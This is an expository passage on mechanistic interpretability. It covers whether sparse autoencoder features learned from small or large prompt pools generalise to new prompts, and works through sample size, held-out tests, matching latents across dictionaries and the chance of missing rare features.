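# Do interpretability features learned from a set of prompts hold on new prompts? Overfitting, held-out tests and sample size

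## Feature dictionaries, prompt pools and what can generalise

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal workings. Most of the work concerns language models, and since 2023 one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks a language model's internal states into pieces that people may be able to interpret. Researchers choose a set of texts, run the language model on them, record its internal states, and train the SAE on the recordings. Do the pieces learned from one set of texts still hold on new texts, and how large must the set be before we should expect them to?

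### From a prompt to a sparse code

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE researchers use, an activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

The individual numbers in a model's activations rarely have a clear meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that a model stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. If only a few properties are present at any one token, each activation should be close to a sum of a few directions, and a learning algorithm might recover those directions.

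An SAE attempts this with an encoder, a rule that keeps most of its units at zero, and a decoder. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used, the two computations are

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation and x̂ the reconstruction. The vector z has one entry for each unit of the SAE, E and D are matrices of weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit, or latent, has two directions. One is a row of E, which detects something in the activation, and the other is a column of D, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The columns of D make up the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs, uses "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the property that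 the language model is supposed to represent. The distinction matters because people disagree about whether a given latent corresponds to any feature.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z, so every active latent increases the loss.

For example, take an activation x = (3.1, 3.9), set the offsets to zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents, at strengths 3.1 and 3.9, rebuild x with zero error, and their strengths sum to 7.0. The third latent alone, at strength 4.98, gives (2.988, 3.984), with a squared error of about 0.02 and a sum of 4.98. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.70 and about 0.52, so training favours the single latent. With λ = 0 the two-latent code has the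 lower loss.

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and they trained on the reconstruction error alone. If the encoder directions in the toy case equal the dictionary directions, the three latents are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98, and TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that, without a sparsity constraint, an SAE could simply memorise its training data. "Copy" may be more accurate than "memorise", because the SAE could also reconstruct activations it never saw in training. A dictionary with one latent for the positive half and one for the negative half of each of the 2,304 coordinates (4,608 latents in all) rebuilds every activation exactly, including those from new prompts. It therefore generalises perfectly, even though it explains nothing.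 Gao and colleagues describe a similar degenerate case at the opposite extreme, where an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 can give every possible activation its own latent.

Researchers therefore report two numbers together. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation; under TopK it is simply k, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, recommend comparing dictionaries at values from 20 to 200. Explained variance (EV) measures the reconstruction:

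EV = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. If the squared error averages 0.3 and the squared distance from the average activation is 1.5, EV is 80%. Many papers give the other 20% instead, as the fraction of variance unexplained.

A high score of this kind can make a dictionary look better than it is. Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, back into GPT-4 and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance, on the usual scale where zero is the model's performance with the activation removed. The missing 1.8% was enough to reduce GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of its compute.

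### Prompts, activations and unique activations

The prompt pool is the set of prompts whose activations go into training. Papers report its size in different units, which can give very different numbers. Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries on 10,000 documents, which yielded about 7 million activations, or about 700 per document. Which number to treat as the sample size depends on the claim. Neighbouring tokens in a document share a topic, an author and a format, so for a claim about kinds of text, 10,000 is probably the more accurate sample size.

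A much smaller pool of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, gives 2,000 activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a common dictionary size, 16,384 latents, for activations of 2,304 numbers each. With this pool, that is about eight latents for every activation, and the two weight matrices hold about 75 million adjustable numbers against 4.6 million numbers of data. If 32 latents were active per token, the average latent would fire about four times in the pool. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of this width on 4 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, so the whole pool would fill less than half of one batch. Gao and colleagues treat a latent as dead only after 10 million tokens without activity, so 2,000 tokens are too few to distinguish a dead latent from one that rarely fires.

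The pool may contain fewer than 2,000 distinct activations. Language models of this type compute a token's activation only from that token and the ones before it. If the 100 prompts come from a template, a fixed sentence frame in which only a few words change, and the first eight tokens are always the same, then the first eight activations are identical in every prompt. The pool then contains 8 + 100 × 12 = 1,208 distinct activations.

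Longer training can also inflate the apparent sample size, because an SAE can go over the same stored activations many times, a practice called replay. Gao and colleagues trained their baseline SAEs for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, which makes 51.2 billion training examples but at most 6.4 billion unique activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used each selected activation once, so its "5 million tokens" means 5 million separate activations. Matching the 4 billion examples of the Gemma Scope recipe with a pool of 2,000 activations would take two million passes. Whether an SAE would then memorise the pool is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

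### Training, validation and held-out data

Training data are the activations used to fit the SAE's weights. Validation data are used to choose among finished or half-finished SAEs, for example to pick λ, k or when to stop training. Held-out data come from prompts that were not used for training or validation, or to choose which latents to discuss or what to call them. The last condition is easy to break. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a billion tokens, then searches 100 prompts for the latent that best separates true from false statements. Even if the dictionary is well trained, the latent's accuracy on those 100 prompts is not a held-out result, because the researcher used them to choose the latent.

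*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses up to 500 million tokens for training and separate sets of 65,536 tokens for validation and for calibration. For each of 113 classification tasks, it selects the best one or five latents on the task's training examples and reports accuracy on the task's test examples.

The generalisation gap is the score on training data minus the score on held-out data. A dictionary with an EV of 90% on its own prompts and 70% on new ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. A bad dictionary can still have a small gap if both scores are low, and the copying dictionary above has no gap.

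The size of the gap also depends on how new the held-out data are. To study SAE errors, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) drew about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, fitted a linear regression on a random 150,000 of them and tested it on the other 97,000. The two sets shared no activations but came from the same passages. Such a split may be fine for a regression on general text but misleading for a claim about new prompts.

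### Four things that may carry over

"The features generalise" can mean at least four things:

- Reconstruction: the dictionary rebuilds activations from new prompts about as well as those from its own pool.
- Identity: someone who trains a second dictionary, on other prompts or from another random start, finds the same latents again.
- Meaning: the description attached to a latent still picks out the texts that activate it.
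- Use: a latent that predicted something, or changed the model's behaviour when researchers altered it, does so on new prompts as well.

Reconstruction, meaning and use are tested differently. Explained variance (EV) on held-out prompts measures reconstruction. The standard test of meaning is automated interpretation, in which a language model sees examples that activate a latent, writes a description, and then uses the description to judge which other texts activate the latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, scores its latents this way. Tests of use are more varied. In one from SAEBench, researchers alter latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check that it still says people in Paris speak French.

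Success on one of these does not establish success on another. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 50 million, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million reference. But in the BatchTopK design, a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a whole batch, only 29% of the latents had a close counterpart in the reference dictionary. With 5 million, the reconstruction gap was still modest, but only 2% of the latents had a close counterpart.

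When the same researchers replaced random sampling with a procedure that picks activations far apart from one another, feature descriptions scored better in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstruction tended to get worse. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the conventional measures but substantially better at separating concepts.

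A latent can also have a clear meaning even if a second training run would not find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a latent that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on test texts, but the nearest latent in a second dictionary trained on identical data was unrelated to it.

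### When two latents count as the same

Claims about identity rest on a way of comparing dictionaries, and the choice of method affects the answer. The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 12 in another. The comparison uses directions instead. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees, would be a loose match in two dimensions, but in this space it is far too high to be a coincidence.

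The simplest procedure matches each latent to the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to make the total similarity as high as possible. Suppose latents A and B in one dictionary have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent P in the other, and 0.6 and 0.3 with latent Q. The simplest procedure matches both A and B to P. One-to-one matching pairs A with Q and B with P, because their total similarity is 1.4, compared with 1.2 for A with P and B with Q. This leaves out the most similar pair, A and P. In practice the choice of procedure seldom matters much; Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matching latents with either one.

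Their definition of a shared latent is now common. They match the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and both similarities are at least 0.7. The threshold has some basis in the data, since the similarities fell into a high group and a low group with few in between. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differing only in their random starting weights, shared 42% of their latents. This suggests that even unlimited data might not have brought the 29% from Ghosh and colleagues close to 100%.

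In the 5-million-activation dictionary, 2% of latents passed the full test, but without the threshold the two matchings gave the same partner for 67%. These partners can be poor matches. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, in the middle of the range, where one latent responds to medical topics, particularly cancer, and its partner responds to mathematical expressions and code. They picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *Position* (2025), which urges the field to prioritise feature consistency, proposes a score that averages similarity over all matched pairs and needs no threshold. However, an average of 0.6 could come from many middling matches or from a mixture of nearly identical and very dissimilar pairs.

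Researchers disagree about what the prompt pool should look like. Some hold that a few well-chosen prompts suffice if they bring out the behaviour under study. Others hold that a dictionary needs a large and varied set of activations, because a small pool gives most latents hardly any training signal. Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical, holding that no amount of data by itself shows that the features are real, since dictionaries trained on the same billions of tokens still learn different sets of features.

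## The case for learning features from a small set of prompts

The argument for small prompt pools is that a narrow question needs few features. A general dictionary needs latents for Byzantine history, Python code and thousands of other subjects, because any of them may come up. A researcher studying how a model picks the right name at the end of one type of sentence needs none of these. If that task involves 50 features, more than 99% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 are unrelated to it, as are most of the billions of tokens in the dictionary's training set.

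A well-designed pool also helps the SAE learn the right distinction. Suppose the prompts come in pairs that differ only in the behaviour under study, and the two activations in a pair differ by a vector d. If the SAE gives both activations the same code, its best reconstruction is their midpoint, which leaves a squared error of ‖d‖²/4 on each. Two different codes can remove that error, so training favours a dictionary that separates the pair. This argument is weaker when the prompts also differ in other ways. If the difference between two topics is ten times as long as d, merging the topics causes a hundred times as much error as merging the pair, and an SAE with few latents will probably separate the topics first.

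Small runs also take little compute. If an SAE trains in three seconds, a researcher can train it a thousand times in under an hour, on different samples of prompts and from different starting weights, and see which results recur. Few people can do that with an SAE that needs billions of activations.

### Ten prompts and 144 attention heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, took this idea close to its limit. They looked for circuits, groups of model components that together carry out a task. Their components were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

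They chose three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out the circuit:

- Indirect object identification: the model completes "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" with "Sam".
- Greater-than: the model completes "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" with a number above 24.
- Docstring: a smaller, four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

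Each task has 250 positive prompts, which the model can complete correctly only by using the circuit, and 250 negative prompts, which look similar but have no correct completion. In the first task, for instance, a negative prompt has a third person, Andrej, handing over the model.

O'Neill and Bui first run the model on each prompt and average each head's output over all token positions, which gives one vector of 768 numbers per head. They train an SAE with 200 latents on the vectors from ten prompts, five positive and five negative. They then pass the vectors from all 500 prompts through the trained encoder and keep only the index of the strongest latent for each head on each prompt, which they call the head's code. Each head's score is the share of its distinct codes that appear only on positive prompts. For example, a head with codes 3, 17, 42 and 90 on positive prompts and only 3 and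 17 on negative ones scores 0.5, because two of its four codes appear only on positive prompts.

The training set is larger than "ten examples" suggests. Ten prompts over 144 heads give 1,440 training vectors, or about 1.1 million numbers, while the SAE has fewer than 310,000 adjustable weights. The SAE also has fewer latents than its input has dimensions, so it can't simply copy its input as a wide dictionary can. But the sample size for a claim about kinds of prompts is still ten, each head contributes only ten vectors, and the averaging mixes in whatever text the prompts share.

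O'Neill and Bui measured success by the ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen head from the known circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen head outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared their method with automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output, and with two older methods, head importance score for pruning (HISP) and subnetwork probing (SP). The table gives their results for scoring heads individually. For the older methods, it shows the better result from two ways of removing a component.

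| Task | SAE, same settings for all tasks | SAE, tuned per task | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Greater-than | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 |
| Docstring | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 |

With the same settings throughout, the SAE does clearly better on indirect objects and slightly worse on docstrings. On greater-than, it leads SP by 0.021, less than the variation of about 0.058 between its own runs. A second version, which scores pairs of heads by the codes that occur together, does about as well as HISP on indirect objects (0.840 against 0.836) and worse than ACDC on docstrings (0.914 against 0.972). But the whole SAE process takes a few seconds on GPT-2 small, while ACDC can take hours.

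### How much the known circuits helped

O'Neill and Bui chose ten prompts by comparing their results with the known circuit. They trained SAEs on different numbers of prompts and found that five to ten gave the best ROC AUC. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, more training prompts made the score worse. They used the same comparison to choose the type of negative prompt and the way of normalising the scores, and to search for the best number of latents and sparsity penalty. Someone working on a new task without a known circuit could not make these choices this way.

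It is hard to say how much the tuning inflated the results. The scores changed little across 100 SAEs with different widths and penalties, and a single group of settings worked reasonably well on all three tasks, so the effect of those two choices is probably small. But the shared settings were also chosen using the same three circuits. A cleaner test would be to choose everything, including the number of prompts, on two of the tasks and then score the third.

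O'Neill and Bui used the other 490 prompts to decide when to stop training and then to count codes, so those prompts were not held out either. This matters less than it would for a claim about latents, because the circuits they compared against came from other people's work. But "ten examples" describes only the SAE's training. Ten prompts were also enough for the counting step on the indirect-object and docstring tasks, but the greater-than task needed all 500.

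O'Neill and Bui also tried a simpler method without an SAE, scoring each head by the length of the difference between its average outputs on positive and negative prompts. With ten prompts, this did worse than the SAE on every task. With about 500, it reached 0.80 to 0.85 on indirect objects and greater-than, close to the SAE's 0.853 and 0.832. So the SAE adds little on greater-than, where the SAE method needs 500 prompts anyway. On docstrings, the simpler method got worse with more prompts, which is some evidence that the SAE is more reliable.

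Two further tests did not rely on circuits that people had found by hand. In small models compiled from known programs, the method perfectly identified the right components on four tasks, but O'Neill and Bui made the negative examples by corrupting those components directly, and they call the task relatively simple. They also looked for the heads that continue a repeated sequence of tokens. When they kept about 12 to 15 heads of a 16-head model, its predictions nearly matched the full model's. This is weak evidence that the method finds a small circuit, because they kept most of the heads.

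The evidence for the narrow pool itself is better. When O'Neill and Bui added random web text to the training set for the indirect-object task, the score fell. When they replaced the negative prompts for the greater-than task with unrelated sentences, the score fell considerably. Both results fit the argument about paired prompts, since unrelated text gives the SAE other differences to represent with its latents.

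This evidence concerns which heads take part in a task. It doesn't show that the latents mean anything in particular, and O'Neill and Bui list the limited interpretability of their codes as a weakness. When they trained an SAE with 100 latents on greater-than prompts and plotted its output, the points separated almost perfectly by century but only loosely by the two-digit year, which the model needs to answer correctly. The SAE had picked up a large difference between the prompts that the task doesn't depend on.

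### Dictionaries for one domain

A less extreme version of the view keeps the narrow question but allows much more data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text. O'Neill had trained on ten prompts a year earlier. This time the data was about 195,000 medical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, and the SAEs were trained on activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. That is about an eightieth of what the Gemma Scope recipe uses, but it is not small in the way the last example was, since with 16,384 latents and 20 active per token, the average latent fires about 60,000 times.

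The medical SAEs trained by O'Neill and colleagues explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at similar sparsity. Their errors were also harder to predict linearly from the activations, which the researchers take as a sign that fewer simple features were missing. The latents they show respond to infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations or fractures of the femur, while their Gemma Scope examples on the same text include latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The descriptions of these ordinary-word latents were about as accurate as those of the medical ones, so the comparison mainly shows that a medical SAE has more medical latents.

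It is less clear whether the gain extends to other medical text, because 94% of the examples come from one collection of entrance-exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues used 40 examples to write each latent's description and another 50 to test it, but drew both sets from the corpus that had trained the SAE. They describe no separate set of held-out questions. With 60,000 activations per latent, plain memorisation seems unlikely to explain a gain of this size. It is more plausible that the dictionary has learned the style of exam questions and would do worse on, say, a doctor's notes. O'Neill and colleagues propose training on 2 billion or more medical tokens from textbooks and research papers as the next step.

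A researcher with a small domain corpus can start from a general SAE, either by continuing to train it on the corpus or by training a small SAE on only the part of each activation that the general SAE fails to reconstruct. On Gemma 2B, with textbook collections of 1 to 10 million tokens per subject, continued training restores slightly more of the model's ability to predict text than the second method does, and about as much as a small SAE trained from scratch. However, continued training barely changes the encoder, so the latents respond to the same examples as before and keep the same descriptions.

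The SAEs trained on leftovers learn latents that are rarer in ordinary web text and less similar to those in the general dictionary. Two raters, who did not know which SAE a latent came from, also judged these latents more specific to mathematics and biology than those of small SAEs trained from scratch. The raters looked at examples from both web text and the textbooks, which is a modest check on text outside the training corpus. Some latents fail this check because they never fire on the web text, such as one that responds to associativity in the mathematics textbooks. If the aim is to find new features, the best use of a small corpus may be to add to a large dictionary rather than to replace it.

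### Features as hypotheses about a dataset

Sometimes the researcher wants to understand the prompt pool itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) look for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as how many clicks a news headline gets. They use an embedding model to turn each whole text into one vector of 1,536 numbers, instead of using a language model's activations at each token, so the number of training vectors equals the number of texts.

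They train an SAE on these vectors without showing it the outcomes. A regression with a sparsity penalty then selects the latents that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes each one in words. Each description, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked", is a hypothesis that someone can test without the SAE.

Movva and colleagues also work out how much predictive power a description can lose. Let Z be 1 when the latent fires and Ẑ be 1 when the description is true of the text. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, the separation score is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property:

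S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

S(Ẑ) has the same definition with Ẑ in place of Z. They prove that |S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where

δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Recall is how often the description is true when the latent fires, and precision is how often the latent fires when the description is true. Suppose a latent fires on 5% of texts and has a separation of 0.30. If its description has 95% recall and 90% precision, δ is about 0.11, and the description's separation must be at least 0.19. If recall falls to 70%, δ is about 0.32, which is larger than the latent's separation, so the description is no longer guaranteed to have any.

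The inequality covers only the step from latent to description. The selected latents still need a test on held-out texts, since some may have predicted the outcome in this sample by chance. On three real tasks (headline engagement, the party of speakers in Congress, and restaurant ratings), 45 of 60 hypotheses from Movva and colleagues' method were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 from any of the three other methods they tested. Their method also recovered more of the correct hypotheses on synthetic data with known answers.

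A small set of prompts seems to me better suited to this than to finding a language model's features, because the researcher can discard the SAE once it has produced the hypotheses.

In this approach, a hypothesis generalises if it holds on new headlines, even if the latent behind it does not reappear in a second dictionary. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) further separates feature learning from hypothesis testing by taking an SAE that other people trained on an outside corpus and testing the hypotheses on the researcher's own data. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that a researcher can look for latents that predict the outcome after accounting for other known variables.

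### Where the approach stands in 2026

Supporters of SAEs now make a narrower case for them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful when the researcher does not know in advance which concept matters. When the concept is known, simpler methods such as logistic regression or prompting have often done better. This weakens the case for using SAEs on pools of positive and negative prompts, because whoever writes the prompts has already decided what separates them. It may also explain why a plain difference of averages, given enough prompts, nearly matched O'Neill and Bui's SAE.

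Researchers now often use narrow data to adapt a large dictionary. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) started from Gemma Scope SAEs and built classifiers that detect AI-written text. Their training set had 610,000 documents. They compared the original SAEs, SAEs trained further on the detection texts, and SAEs adapted to a version of Gemma 2 2B that they had first fine-tuned as a detector. In each case they kept only latents whose descriptions predicted their activity well. They tested the classifiers on documents similar to the training set and on a separate test set with a different distribution.

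| Classifier | ROC AUC, similar documents | ROC AUC, different distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 |
| SAEs with further training | 0.969 | 0.953 |
| Fine-tuned model with adapted SAEs | 0.992 | 0.824 |

Further training on the narrow data helped most on the unfamiliar documents. Without the filter on descriptions, the gain on these documents was much smaller (0.942 to 0.959), so the extra training may mainly have produced more latents that people can describe. Specialising the language model as well gave the best score on familiar documents and the worst on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar documents alone would have ranked that version first.

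## The case for large and varied activation sets

Small prompt pools work best when the researcher already knows which prompts matter. Most arguments for large activation sets come from researchers who don't know this in advance, because they want a general inventory of what a model represents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made several of these arguments in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

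### A weak learner with a lot of data

The Anthropic team first tried to build models in which each neuron has one meaning. When that failed, they looked for meaningful directions in the activations of an ordinary model. They report that standard dictionary learning methods "had significant issues with overfitting", but give no figures. They also explain why they chose the SAE, which they call a "weak" dictionary learning algorithm.

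One reason was scale. An SAE can train on very large datasets, and Bricken and colleagues believed this was necessary to describe a model that had itself learned from a large and diverse corpus. The other reason was that stronger methods might find too much. Many of them search for the best code for each activation separately:

z*(x) = the z that minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Because this search can take many steps, it may recover a feature that the language model cannot extract from its own activations. An SAE's encoder applies one matrix and one ReLU, much as a layer of the model does, so a feature it detects is probably also available to the model. The encoder must also use the same rule for every activation, which makes it harder to fit the peculiarities of each one, although a wide SAE still has many adjustable weights.

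The team found that more data made features subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret. They ran the model on 40 million passages, took 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the activations so that every batch mixed many passages. Training used just over 8 billion of these 10 billion activations and used none of them twice. They write that avoiding repetition is important for the best results. They also list repeated passes over the data and too many tokens per passage among the causes of dead latents, along with a high learning rate, small batches and long training. This is practical advice, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much harm a given amount of repetition does.

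### The chance of missing a rare feature

The argument about coverage is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a feature fires on a random token with probability p, which researchers call its density. If a pool holds U independent activations, then

P(the feature never fires) = (1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

For p = 1 in 100,000 and U = 25,000, the probability of a miss is about 78%, so an SAE trained on such a pool probably has no examples of the feature to learn from. To reduce that probability to 5%, U must be about 3/p, or 300,000 activations. Even then, one firing is very little to learn a direction from. To expect 100 firings, an arbitrary but modest target, U must be 100/p, or 10 million.

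Bricken and colleagues found densities typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million. The table applies the formula to this range and includes the pool of 2,000 activations that 100 short prompts would give.

| Density | Chance of a miss, 2,000 activations | Chance of a miss, 25,000 activations | Activations for a 95% chance of one firing | Activations for 100 expected firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
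| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | almost 0% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 8% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 78% | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.8% | 98% | 3 million | 100 million |

The first row gives some support to the use of small pools. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents and 32 active per token, the average density is about 1 in 500, so 25,000 activations would contain many examples of an average latent. This average is misleading if a few latents fire very often, but the formula clearly allows common features to be learned from a small pool.

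A latent that rarely fires does not always represent a rare feature. In one of the Anthropic dictionaries, the latents formed two clusters, one with firing rates around 1 in 100,000 and the other around 1 in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more active cluster seemed interpretable, but almost none in the less active one did. The team suspected that the less active cluster was an artefact of training.

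The formula assumes independent activations, but tokens from the same document are far from independent. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about chess, and a chess feature fires on 10% of the tokens in those documents. Its density is 1 in 100,000, so a sample of 300,000 independent activations would have a 95% chance of including at least one where the feature fires. But if the activations come from all the tokens of 429 documents, each 700 tokens long, the chance that any of the documents is about chess is only 4%. Raising it to 95% takes about 30,000 documents, or 21 million activations.

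Sampling fewer tokens per document helps a lot. Taking ten random tokens from each of 30,000 documents also yields 300,000 activations, but it raises the chance that the chess feature fires at least once from 4% to about 86%. This is the main argument for making an activation set varied as well as large. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) varied its data by taking only the first 256 tokens of each English Wikipedia article, which spread about 500 million tokens over nearly two million articles. It then added articles from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages.

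### Common concepts get latents first

If coverage matters, common concepts should have latents more often than rare ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet describe them. A human rater then decided whether any description singled out the concept.

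They compared the results with how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the training data. The concepts were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 in each category. Common elements almost always had a latent, while elements that the text rarely or never mentioned did not. Larger dictionaries also had latents for rarer concepts.

In all three dictionaries, a concept had about a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

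Templeton and colleagues then argue that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, and larger dictionaries learn proportionally rarer features, training data must grow in proportion to N.

The experiment doesn't test that last step, and its main finding has two possible explanations. The SAEs trained on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's own training text, so a concept that is common in one is common in the other, and Sonnet may represent common concepts more clearly. The researchers point out this problem. A better test would keep the language model fixed and change how often a concept appears in the SAE's data.

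It is also unclear whether rare concepts lack latents because there is too little data or because there are too few latents. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, and about 7% of its latents were dead. If the Anthropic rule held for this dictionary, a concept at the threshold would have appeared more than 2,500 times during training. Coverage alone requires far fewer appearances, which suggests that competition for latents matters at least as much as the number of examples.

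Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries of different sizes until the reconstruction error stopped improving, and measured how many tokens this took. The number grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary with ten times as many latents therefore needed about 4 to 4.5 times as many tokens.

With a fixed number of latents active per token, this means that each latent fires fewer times during training as the dictionary grows. At the GPT-4 rate, the average latent fires about 45% as many times in a dictionary ten times as wide, and about 9% as many times in one a thousand times as wide. Gao and colleagues note that the trend must break at some point, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would approach zero. They didn't have the resources to keep training their largest dictionary until it stopped improving.

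The two growth rates may be compatible because they refer to different goals. Rare latents contribute little to the average error, so reconstruction can level off before the SAE has learned them well. This fits the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, where smaller samples were enough for good reconstruction but not for finding the same latents. For a claim about rare features, the proportional rule is probably the safer guide, even though it rests on an assumption.

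### From millions of activations to billions

Training sets have grown quickly. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues typically trained on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes, though some dictionaries got ten. A run took less than an hour on one graphics card. The Anthropic team published its run on 8 billion activations within weeks of that work.

By 2025 the largest runs had grown further. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-4o activations from 136 billion tokens in a single pass. Publicly released SAEs are now normally trained on billions of tokens, as the list of releases in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) illustrates. That paper's experiments used 200 million activations in each of eight runs on Pythia-70M, one of the two small open models that Cunningham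 and colleagues had mainly studied.

| Work | Latents | Training activations | Activations per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, a dictionary twice the model's width | 1,024 | 5–50 million | 5,000–50,000 |
| Bricken and colleagues, main dictionary | 4,096 | 8 billion | 2 million |
| Gao and colleagues, largest dictionary | 16 million | 40 billion | 2,500 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 65,000 |
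| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 | 200 million | 12,000 |

The ratios in the last column do not rise steadily. Much of the growth in data went into wider dictionaries, and the largest GPT-4 dictionary had fewer activations per latent than the small ones from 2023. All the ratios are still far above the one activation for every eight latents in the 100-prompt example.

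### Why a single pass helps

A large dataset also makes it possible to train without replay. Suppose that at step t the SAE has weights θₜ and receives an activation xₜ that it has never seen. If xₜ is an independent draw from the same source as all the others, then

E[ℓ(θₜ, xₜ)] = L(θₜ)

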